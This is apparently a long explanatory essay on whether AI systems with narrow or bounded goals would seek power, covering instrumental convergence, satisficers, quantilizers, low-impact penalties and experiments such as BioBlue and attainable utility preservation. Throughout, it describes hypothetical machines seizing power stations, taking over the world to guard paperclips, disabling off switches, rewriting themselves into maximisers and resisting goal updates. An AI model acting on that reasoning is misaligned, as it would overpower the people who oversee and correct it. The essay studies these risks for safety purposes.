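| Goal | With moderate resources | With extreme resources | Chance of success needed to justify the attempt |
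|---|---|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | 1,000 paperclips | 100,000 paperclips | More than 1% |
| Deliver one parcel | 0.98 chance of delivery | 0.99 chance of delivery | More than about 99% |

The paperclip machine should make the attempt even if it will probably fail, assuming that its utility is simply the number of paperclips. The delivery machine should make it only if it is almost sure to succeed. Extreme resources are useful to both, and both goals are about a small class of objects, but the paperclip machine is far more dangerous because it could achieve much more with those resources. Giving a machine a goal about a narrow subject doesn't limit how much more it could achieve.

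These thresholds are also why a machine's abilities matter. A weak machine would almost certainly fail to seize a power station, so it has good reason to buy electricity instead. If its chance of success later rose above the threshold, seizing the station would serve the same goal better.

### Random desires and small biases

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from ignorance about an agent's goals. Gallow draws the desires of an imaginary agent, Sia, at random and uses decision theory to work out what she would tend to choose. Sia is somewhat more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, and somewhat more likely to preserve her desires, as Bostrom predicted. In an online discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow also describes a bias towards actions that give Sia more choices later.

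A bias makes a choice more likely, but not necessarily very likely, and biases can conflict. Acquiring new technology might give Sia many more choices, but it would also make her future harder to predict, so one bias favours it and another counts against it. Gallow had "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a case that a reader proposed.

Another reader thought it obvious that most random agents would gain control early and use it later. Gallow was not confident about that, and pointed to the paper's proof that if Sia chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is as likely to prefer one as the other for any two plans.

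This does not rule out a general tendency. The machine at the fork has four plans, and each is as likely to be better than any other as it is to be worse, but three of the four begin with a right turn. With 99 end states on the right and one on the left, 99 plans in 100 would begin that way, so a bias towards more choices can be very strong. Its strength depends on how many later choices there are and how much they are worth having.

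However, the number of choices is a poor guide to their value. Gallow's random desires are independent, so how much Sia likes one possible world doesn't predict how much she likes another. Real goals are rarely like that. A machine that likes a world with a million paperclips will also like the same world with one pebble moved. If the 99 end states differ only in the position of a pebble, the paperclip machine in effect has only one option on the right. This weakens arguments from counting, including arguments that machines would seek power. But we can still ask what a particular goal needs, and it is easier to explain why a paperclip machine would want electricity than why a random agent would.

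### From some power to a catastrophic amount

Nobody needs a theorem to believe that a machine might have a use for more electricity. The prediction that worries people is that machines would take so much that humanity permanently lost control of its future. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual defences of instrumental convergence don't reach this prediction, because they run together three different claims:

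- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in a catastrophic way.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Most people pursue money to roughly this extent. Few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. To predict a catastrophe, we need to show that machines would pursue money and power much further than most people do.

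One argument for this is that developers will fail to give machines the goals they intend. Thorstad agrees that they will fail to some extent. But a machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals without being a threat to anyone. A catastrophe would require an error so large that the machine gives far too little weight to human control, or values something else so much that human control hardly counts.

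Thorstad doubts that the familiar examples show errors this large. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. The system and the game were both simple, and a language model can easily explain why the strategy is a mistake. In another example, from Stuart Russell, a superintelligent machine with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with only this goal. It refused to give anyone tumours and said that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

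The answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence of what a system would do, because describing a good decision is easier than making one when the bad option would help with the task.

Thorstad also makes several objections to the theorem about counting goals. The theorem supports, at most, the claim that machines would avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues only conjectured the further step, that machines would gather resources at everyone else's expense. An agent that wants to save the whales might also keep its options open, but that alone wouldn't threaten anybody.

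Another objection is a thought experiment in which engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, an enormous network of states that the machine can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Defenders of the theorem can accept this, but then engineers could make dangerous machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sensible machine would treat all these states as much the same, but then it is hard to see why the number of states should matter in the original case.

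The second reply is surely correct, and it limits what we can learn by counting goals. But it gives us no reason to think a paperclip machine would accept being switched off. The machine makes no paperclips when it is off or in Dreamland, so it has a reason to avoid both, and we can see this without counting goals.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about actual agents by rearranging their goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get someone who would rather rob her. That doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been that person, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, just as training doesn't assign a machine's goals at random. We could list a hundred more ways to harm her, each of them best under some rearrangement of his values, but that wouldn't make him any more likely to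 harm her.

This makes the theorem a poor basis for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. A better estimate would need evidence about what training produces, which the theorem was not meant to provide.

None of this makes a narrow goal safer. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he values many things besides money, and GPT-4o rejected the tumours on grounds other than speed. A machine with only one goal would have no other values to weigh against it. It might still leave the bank alone, but only because it expected to get caught, had an easier way to raise the money, or already had as much as it could use.

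## Whether a goal that can be completed makes the machine stop

A machine that needs only ten paperclips can't use much wire, and it seems to have no use for a power station. In the 2010 discussion, Kruel asked why engineers who could explain to a machine what a paperclip is couldn't also tell it to make ten instead of as many as possible. If setting such a limit works, the machine would lose its main reason to risk seizing vast resources.

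### Clip and the ten paperclips

One commenter answered Kruel with a character called Clip, whose utility function is roughly to ensure that the universe contains 100 more paperclips than it did when Clip started. Clip makes the 100 paperclips, fills the solar system with defences around them, and sends out probes to destroy anything that might ever cause the loss of one. Clip accepts no chance of success below certainty, so it is a maximiser with a bounded goal, although the commenter called it a satisficer.

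Part of the trouble is how Clip's goal is worded. The goal covers every paperclip in the universe, so if someone throws one away anywhere, Clip is one short. The goal also has no end date, so Clip has to guard the paperclips forever. Engineers could avoid both problems by asking for ten new paperclips in a particular tray at noon.

Bostrom's version, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), depends less on careless wording. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group, summarises it using a machine whose goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the machine has apparently made them, it always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by doing nothing, because its camera might be faulty or its memory of counting them might be false. It can never reduce the probability of a mistake to zero, so it always has some reason to build more equipment for checking.

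A commenter on the reading group's post pointed out that the machine might even take over the world before making the first paperclip. Suppose somebody has a 2 per cent chance of interrupting the machine if it starts work now, and the machine has a 1 per cent chance of failing if it first tries to take control of the planet. If the goal sets no deadline, taking control first is more likely to succeed, with a 99 per cent chance rather than 98 per cent. In the commenter's story, a heavily armoured factory eventually makes exactly ten paperclips, and then the factory and the machine shut down forever.

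### What a recount is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why the machine keeps checking and what would make it stop. Suppose the machine has made its paperclips and is 0.999 sure that there are exactly ten. The utility is 1 if there are exactly ten and 0 otherwise. A recount helps only because the machine can correct any mistake it finds. One recount raises the chance of ending up with exactly ten to 0.9995, and a second raises it to 0.9997.

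| Recounts | Chance of exactly ten | Expected utility if each recount costs 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9992 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.9991 |

If recounts carry no penalty, a maximiser does both recounts and then looks for another way to check. If each carries a penalty of 0.0003, the machine stops after the first, because the first adds 0.0005 but the second would add only 0.0002.

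A satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 could stop without recounting, because 0.999 already meets the threshold. But recounting for a century would meet it too, so the satisficer's rule doesn't require it to stop.

However many checks the machine carries out, together they can't raise the probability that it has met its goal by more than 0.001, the doubt it started with. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if the machine gives up almost nothing it values by acting further. That is plausible for a machine with a single goal. Electricity matters to it only as a means, and once the paperclips exist it has little else to use electricity for. A person has other goals, such as eating dinner, that an evening of counting paperclips would interfere with.

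Designers could build a penalty into U, but it would have to cover the right actions. If it covered only recounts, the machine could still build a wall around the tray without penalty. In 2010, one commenter suggested a more general approach, with diminishing returns and rising penalties as the machine's activities grow. Another replied that the machine would still have reason to expand early, to protect its later returns from anyone who might switch it off. That objection applies to a machine that expects to keep gaining utility, but it is much weaker if the machine has one small job and a deadline.

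### Different ways to limit a goal

The goal "Make ten paperclips" limits only how many paperclips the machine should make. Designers can also limit how long it works, what resources it uses or how certain it must be of success, or they can repeatedly ask for a fixed amount. Each of these limits removes a different reason to continue.

| Limit | Example | What the machine no longer has reason to do | What it may still have reason to do |
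|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Make exactly ten | Make an eleventh | Check and guard the ten |
| Deadline | Have ten in the tray at noon | Check or guard them after noon | Take drastic steps before noon |
| Resources | Use at most one kilowatt-hour | Run large projects of its own | Get others to use their electricity |
| Certainty | Be at least 95 per cent sure of ten | Check further once it is that sure | Use any method to become that sure |
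| Repetition | Make ten every day | Make more than ten today | Protect tomorrow's production |

A deadline is the clearest way to remove the machine's reason to keep checking. If the goal is to have a certain number of paperclips in the tray at noon, nothing the machine does after noon can change whether it succeeded. But it has no reason to stop either, because every action then has the same expected utility. To make it stop, designers would have to add a default action, such as switching off.

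A goal to do something "as soon as possible" works differently from a goal with a deadline. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to gather resources or improve its own mind first, because that would make you wait longer. That seems right until the milk arrives. Afterwards, the agent might wonder whether it really delivered the milk, and since late milk is better than none, it has a reason to check. If you ask for milk within the next ten minutes instead, the agent no longer has that reason once the ten minutes are up.

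A short deadline also limits preparation. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons and goals that need few resources make building infrastructure less worthwhile than working on the goal directly. A deadline fifty years away would leave plenty of time to build infrastructure.

Readers of that post suggested limits on energy, computing steps and the area in which the machine may act. The reader who proposed the energy limit wanted it to include everything under the machine's control, but didn't know how to define that. If the machine persuades its owner to hire a guard for the tray, it is hard to say whose energy the guard is using. Another suggestion was to let the machine be 89 to 95 per cent certain. Taken literally, that range would give a machine that was 99.9 per cent certain a reason to become less certain, so a minimum would be better.

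### Whether drastic steps are worth the risk

Defenders of narrow goals have another reply to Bostrom, which doesn't require designers to penalize checking. If a machine seized the world's resources to recount its paperclips, people might resist and destroy it, or it might cause an accident it hadn't foreseen. After thousands of ordinary recounts, these risks would surely be larger than the chance that it had miscounted, so it wouldn't seize the resources.

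Let p be the machine's chance of success if it stops now, and r the chance that a drastic step ruins the goal. The drastic step gives at most a 1 − r chance of success, so it can be worthwhile only if

r < 1 − p

If the machine's confidence p that it has made its ten paperclips is 0.999, a drastic step makes sense only if r, the chance that the step ruins everything, is below one in 1,000. Any drastic step by an office robot would be far riskier than that. A far more capable machine might have an r of 0.0001, well below the limit, but it would probably also be better at counting. If it were 0.999999 sure of its count, r would have to be below one in a million. Greater ability reduces both the risk and the doubt, and it isn't obvious which would shrink faster.

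The argument has a gap when the machine has only one job to do. If its goal is to have made ten paperclips and it has made them, being destroyed in a failed takeover doesn't undo that. Only failures that damage the goal count towards r, so a machine whose goal can no longer be damaged might take risks that look reckless to us.

Repeating the goal seems to fill this gap, because a machine that must make exactly ten million paperclips every year still has next year's production to lose. But its success then also depends on whether people will let it continue, which may be far more doubtful than this year's count. A commenter in 2010 made a similar point about a goal of ten paperclips a day, saying that a person would know you don't want them to take over the world to prevent interruptions.

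Suppose the machine's utility is the number of years, out of the next thousand, in which it meets its quota. If it leaves people alone, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that they will shut it down for good. If it took control, it could reduce that chance to 0.01 per cent. If it tried and failed, it would never meet its quota again.

| Period that counts | Expected successful years if it leaves people alone | Expected successful years after taking control | Chance of success needed to justify the attempt |
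|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.99 | 0.9999 | More than about 99% |
| A thousand years | About 99 | About 952 | More than about 10% |

Weak machines fail both tests, but a very capable one might pass the second long before the first, even though the quota is the same in both. The argument that narrow goals are safer is therefore much stronger for goals with a near end date than for goals that limit only the amount. Asking for fewer paperclips each year wouldn't change any figure in the table.

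### Machines that accept a good enough result

A satisficer looks like a more direct solution because it doesn't need the last 0.001 of certainty. One reader of the reading group's post cited Herbert Simon's observation that people also choose something good enough and move on to the next problem.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong imagines a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose threshold is an expected utility of 9. It reaches that threshold once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. Armstrong worries that it could also get there by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser does at least as well on the same utility function as a satisficer would, unless others punish it for being one. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and it can easily rewrite its program, becoming a maximiser may be the simpler way to succeed.

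A commenter gave an example in which the satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its threshold. Sally, whose threshold is 9, is about to toss a coin on a game show. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because it meets her threshold, so her expected utility before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9, which would raise her expected utility to (8 + 10)/2 = 9 and meet her threshold.

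Others have pointed out that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a complete plan before the toss and stick to it. But then she would do exactly what a maximiser does. This problem arises because only the best plan can reach her threshold. With a threshold of 8.5, she could have succeeded without rewriting herself, so designers can reduce the pressure to self-rewrite by setting the threshold well below the best possible result.

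A low threshold has the opposite problem of permitting too much. Suppose a satisficer can meet its threshold by pressing a button once in the next minute. It could press the button and do nothing more, turn itself into a maximiser and then press it, or escape onto the internet and press it from there. All three plans meet the threshold. Armstrong later came to see this as the real problem with satisficers, because a plan can be good enough and still do more than the goal requires. The machine's choice depends on the order in which it considers the plans. A search that began with short, familiar plans would probably find the harmless one first, but designers would have to build that search deliberately.

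A satisficer's behaviour also depends on what its threshold applies to. Another commenter noted that if it applies to the expected number of paperclips, the machine would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ of them, since the expected number is 10. Designers could prevent this by capping utility at nine paperclips, which makes the gamble almost worthless. But a machine that maximises the capped utility has the same reason to keep checking as before, and one that must keep its expected utility above the threshold could blind itself so that bad news never lowers its estimate.

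The research summary *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity *equal* to a target. If the target were a 0.95 chance of ten paperclips, a machine that was already 0.999 sure it had made ten would have overshot, so it would have no reason to check again or seek more certainty in other ways. But many plans could still hit the target, including seizing a factory and then leaving the last paperclip partly to chance, so the designers would need further rules for choosing among plans.

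### Choosing at random among the better actions

A quantilizer deals with the choice among good enough actions by using a *base distribution*, which gives a probability for each possible action. For example, it could describe how often human workers would take each action if they had the same task. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks from it at random. If P(a) is the base probability of an action above the cut-off, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

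Q(a) = P(a) / q

and it never chooses an action below the cut-off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, gives a full definition that also covers ties. If several actions sit exactly at the cut-off, they share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

The formula limits the danger because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Suppose one in a million of the ways workers would do the task leads to a catastrophe. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the workers, and as q gets closer to 0, it behaves more like a maximiser.

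*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who takes an apple at random will very likely get a good one without inspecting each apple, but someone who selects as hard as possible by a faulty standard might end up with the rotten one.

With the ten paperclips, a quantilizer would behave roughly like a very careful employee. Most people would count the paperclips once or twice, and perhaps one in a hundred would count them five times. If q is 0.01, the machine would count about five times and then stop, because the workers in the base distribution almost never do anything as extreme as turning the solar system into counting equipment. The quantilizer's stopping point depends on what workers do, which a satisficer doesn't take into account.

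*Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of what people do may be enough for making paperclips but would help less with tasks nobody has ever managed. Small risks also add up. A machine that made 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, would have about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one.

Developers may also be unwilling to accept the loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses making agents optimise less strongly, on the theory that finding a way to cheat takes more optimisation than doing the task as intended. It predicts that the gain in safety won't justify the lost performance, because the agent becomes worse at planning and carrying out everything it does. It gives a more positive assessment of training that ignores results beyond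 a limited time, which need not harm performance on short tasks. In one set of experiments it cites, combining this training with feedback on whether an overseer approved of the agent's actions prevented language-model agents from cheating in ways that took several steps.

### Experiments with bounded objectives

All these arguments are about agents that follow a rule correctly. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models would keep quantities near a target when told to. It used two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each trial had 100 steps. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, and the quantity also rose or fell at random. If the quantity went too high, the model had to consume nothing and wait.

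Both models usually did well with one quantity. With two independent quantities, each with its own target, they often started well and then pushed one far too high. In one trial, GPT-4o mini still had both quantities close to their target of 100 at step 41, but it kept adding to the second, which finished 227 above the target. In another trial, it increased the amount it added by five units at almost every step, until it was adding 325 at a time and the quantity finished 10,978 above the target.

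*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that models that had begun to overshoot a target usually didn't recover, even though their reward, which the software reported after every step, fell when a quantity went too far past its target. In a separate test with two open-ended objectives and diminishing returns, a hint about the need for balance improved the results considerably, but some failures remained.

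The researchers compare this to the behaviour of a runaway maximiser, but the maximiser Bostrom described would act differently. With this goal, it might check obsessively that the quantity was exactly 100, but it wouldn't add another 325 units when the quantity was already more than 10,000 too high, because that would lower its score. The researchers also suggest that a model may continue the pattern of its recent answers instead of following its instructions. This explanation fits better, because the steady increases of five look very much like such a pattern. Today's models are much more capable, and the paper presents selected trials without overall failure rates, so we can't infer from it how often a current agent would overshoot. It does include an example of a bounded instruction failing for a reason other than a machine trying to become more certain that it has met its goal.

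In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied a bounded reward. In the main experiment, an agent in a small simulated grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It got a reward for reaching the goal and a smaller one for relieving three artificial "needs": to see new views, pick things up and open doors. The needs grew back over time, but relieving them could earn at most 0.75 in total per attempt. Metoyer then let some agents use an action that reset all three needs to zero.

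Without the reset action, agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs. With it, they learned the task in only 2 of 80, and otherwise typically wandered around until they had almost run out of time. Metoyer calculated that an agent could have earned more by resetting its needs once or twice and still reaching the goal. This would have earned at least 1.46 in total, about twice what the agents with the reset action earned. The cap limited how much agents could gain from resetting their needs, but the resets still disrupted their training. Most of these agents kept acting almost at random, so calling them obsessed with resetting would be misleading.

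Penalizing resets helped, much as a penalty for recounting makes the paperclip machine stop. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, agents learned the task in all 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.01, they learned it in only 3 of 20, although a perfect planner facing that penalty in a simplified version of the grid would reset its needs once and then go on to the goal.

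## What happens to things the goal leaves out

A penalty on recounting paperclips works because the designers know which action to penalise, but they can't write a penalty for everything a machine could affect. A goal about paperclips leaves out nearly all of it, including rivers, vases and the neighbours. Researchers call a change a side effect if the agent causes it and the agent's goal neither requires nor penalises it.

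Kruel asked why engineers would have to make a machine care about not harming people, but wouldn't have to make it care about harming them. The reply, that the machine would care more about something else, is easier to assess with numbers.

### Why harm needs no goal of its own

Suppose a river supplies 100 units of water a day, and a factory gets 40 while people downstream get 60. A machine runs the factory and controls the sluice gate, and its only goal is output. Output is 10 times the square root of the factory's water, so 40 units produce about 63. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, but even the hundredth adds 0.5. The machine therefore takes all 100 units, and the people downstream get nothing.

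Engineers gave the machine a goal of producing output, and output depends on water, so it has a reason to take the water. Its goal gives it no reason to leave the water alone, so it can cause a drought without anyone having made it value one.

The machine's circumstances might still limit how much water it takes. It would leave the extra water if the factory's pipes could carry only 40 units, or if the people downstream could cut off its electricity in return. But these limits would end as soon as somebody fitted wider pipes or a generator.

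Engineers could instead subtract a penalty p for each unit the machine takes from others. If w is the factory's water, between 40 and 100 units, the machine then maximises

10√w − p(w − 40)

The machine takes water until the penalty for the next unit would exceed the output that unit adds. It stops at w = 25/p² if that value is between 40 and 100.

| Penalty per unit | Factory's water | Left for others |
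|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.6 | About 69 | About 31 |
| 0.7 | About 51 | About 49 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 60 |

Even with a penalty of 0.5 for other people's loss, the machine takes all their water. The people downstream keep all of it only if the penalty is at least about 0.79. This threshold also depends on how much the factory can make from the water. If new equipment doubled the output from any given amount of water, a machine with the penalty still at 0.8 would go from taking nothing extra to taking everything.

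### When an incomplete goal is sure to do damage

People value both the factory's output and the water downstream, but the machine's goal includes only the output. Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In this example, the extreme value is zero water for everyone else.

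In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when pursuing a goal that omits some of what people value is certain to leave them worse off. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so nobody can increase all of them forever. A robot receives a fixed goal that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps improving the world by that standard until no further improvement is possible.

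Their example is a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers give the system a goal that includes only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, and assuming that no attribute can fall below zero, the results might look like this:

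| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does real good at first, and its score never stops rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its goal will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could get a higher score by lowering one of those attributes further and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal.

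An omitted attribute might still be tolerable at its minimum, so the main theorem needs two more conditions. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Then the robot will bring utility below any given level, provided that attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the designers included and however the robot goes about its work.

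The result fails if the omitted attributes can't fall far, for example because a dam guarantees the people downstream 55 units of water. It can also fail if repeating a trade never makes it a worse deal for people. If they always valued a unit of water at exactly one dollar, a robot could keep selling their water at that price without making them worse off overall.

The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that lowering any omitted attribute frees resources the robot can use. But people value many things, such as good jokes, that a paperclip machine would gain almost nothing by spoiling. The theorem is also about where the robot ends up, and designers who switched off the recommendation system partway would be better off than when they started.

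In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace doubts that trained systems would leave things out in this way. Her example is that a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but systems that learn from pictures of faces hardly ever do. Someone writing down human values might forget boredom, while a system that learned them from many examples would more likely get everything slightly wrong. This is a good reason not to apply the theorem directly to learned goals.

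Whether slight errors in a goal matter depends on how hard a machine optimises and how the errors are distributed. A machine that searches for the highest score tends to find cases where the score is too high. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that as very large errors become more common relative to very large real gains, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about learned goals. They consider a fixed goal that scores only outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the best plan for that goal. They assume that nearly all possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to people, and that the present world is much better. Under these conditions, designers would have to supply more information about their preferences than is practical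 to make the goal safe.

In this model the danger comes from competence. An untrained humanoid robot falls over, and a coding agent acting at random at an electricity company would struggle to get a single software change accepted, let alone black out a city. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount makes it useful as well as safe, much as the recommendation system was most useful at an intermediate point. But they don't show that real systems will find the best plan, or that training leaves them with a fixed goal about outcomes.

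Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for people to keep updating the robot's goal to include whatever they currently care about most. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with the updates. But a robot that tries to keep its present goal has a reason to interfere. The second remedy is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain by its own standard is then a real gain, but it is hard to make the robot hold constant things that nobody has listed.

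### Comparing the world with and without the machine

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a penalty on having any large effect at all. The machine would maximise

U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R is the size of its effect on the world, and μ is the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on u so that the machine can't justify an enormous effect with an enormous score.

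To measure R, its impact on the world, the machine compares its predictions for the actual world with its predictions for a world in which it was never switched on. Every action moves some atoms, so the comparison has to ignore trivial differences. One suggestion is to track billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. A machine could make a few paperclips without disturbing many of these, but it could hardly take over the world without doing so.

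Effects the machine can't foresee don't count. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a machine that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and happens to swing a very close election. The result matters a great deal, but the machine couldn't have aimed for it.

They acknowledge faults in this approach, which they didn't test. Designers could start with a very high μ and lower it until the machine did something useful, but the machine might do nothing through a million reductions and become dangerous at the next. There may be no safe setting in between, because even the news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy or later AI research. The river example shows a milder version of this problem, since lowering the penalty from 0.8 to 0.5 takes the machine from complete restraint to none.

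The machine might also find a loophole, or change how it makes predictions, which would change R. Small effects can add up. If sixty factories each took one more unit from the river, the people downstream would have nothing left. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a fix for this, but say it doesn't prove there are no further problems.

Their approach can also rule out effects that people want, such as deflecting an asteroid. They suggest splitting the job between two machines, with one working out a laser's horizontal aim and the other its vertical aim. Each evaluates outcomes only in worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each machine predicts that it will have little effect, but together they hit the asteroid. This fails if the machines can move around and detect each other.

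### Keeping other goals achievable

Some side effects don't come from taking resources. A robot might break a vase because walking round it would take one more step. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a 2016 warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that an agent with a narrow objective might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

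Their own method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), relies on the fact that a broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves vases. Designers give the agent some extra goals, which can be random, and penalise actions that change how well it could achieve them:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the normal reward for taking action a in situation s, and R′ is the reward after the penalty. Qᵢ is how well the agent could then do on extra goal i, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes more able to achieve most goals.

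AUP compares each action with doing nothing *at that step*. Turner and colleagues tested this baseline against others in five small grid worlds. The possible side effects were pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Baseline for the penalty | Tests passed | Side effects |
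|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 of 5 | Crate, person and off switch |
| The starting state | 3 of 5 | Off switch and pallet |
| The world if the agent had never acted | 4 of 5 | Vase |
| Doing nothing at this step | 5 of 5 | None |

In the oddest failure, the agent's task was to save a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an unbroken vase counted as an effect on the world, and the agent was penalized for such effects. It saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, the world in which nobody switched the machine on, seems vulnerable to the same problem.

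A version of AUP that looked only one step ahead disabled the off switch, because the shutdown it was preventing came later. When λ, which sets the size of the penalty, was above 1, the agents never reached the goal in any of these worlds.

These worlds had only a few dozen states each. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), agents played SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agents got rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much they disturbed green cells, which didn't affect the reward. On four tasks, AUP agents did about 28, 75, 63 and 39 per cent as much damage as agents trained the same way without the penalty. They earned noticeably less reward on only one task. These results required only one extra goal, which nobody had designed to protect green cells.

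That is good evidence that designers can reduce side effects without listing them, though a lot of damage remained. Agents with a simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state did less damage than AUP agents on two tasks but earned less reward. On the task where new cells kept appearing at random, these agents usually earned nothing. With a heavy enough AUP penalty, the agent stopped moving. An AUP agent can also do serious damage while still learning.

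AUP might not protect the people on the river very well. It penalises easily reversible actions only lightly, so a machine that could reopen the sluice gate at any time might receive only a small penalty for diverting the water. It would then receive no penalty for leaving the gate as it was, since doing nothing would have the same result. AUP could prevent this only if the machine looked far enough ahead to predict dead crops and had extra goals that depended on crops.

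Later researchers have kept parts of the method. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same step-by-step baseline, partly because an agent that does nothing then gets no penalty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes a version of AUP one of five separate goals. The goals, in order of priority, are to defer to humans, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, have little impact and do the task. The task's value has an upper limit, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for failure at any higher-priority goal.

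This would spare designers from guessing how much to value river water. Nayebi proves that in a simple one-round game, the agent always waits for a human to approve or stop its action. If the agent has learned each goal with only small errors, its chance of breaking the rules stays small in longer games too. According to Nayebi, the remaining problem is to learn each goal accurately. That is still a lot of work, because the agent has to recognise which effects on the world matter.

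None of these penalties shows when a side effect becomes a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from the value of a world in which nobody deploys the agent. A robot that breaks a vase leaves people below this baseline without causing a catastrophe, so they add a much lower reference point, the value of a world whose course is unrelated to what people want. The closer an agent brings us to that point, the more it has undone what human activity achieved. A malicious agent could do even worse, but most people who warn about AI have in mind agents that cause harm without intending it, much as loggers harm animals in a rainforest.

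### Machines that don't push a goal to the limit

The machine at the factory takes every unit of water that raises its score. Grace argues that useful machines needn't behave like this, and describes a range of systems that differ in how closely they maximise utility. A thermostat is at the low end, while a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire is near the high end.

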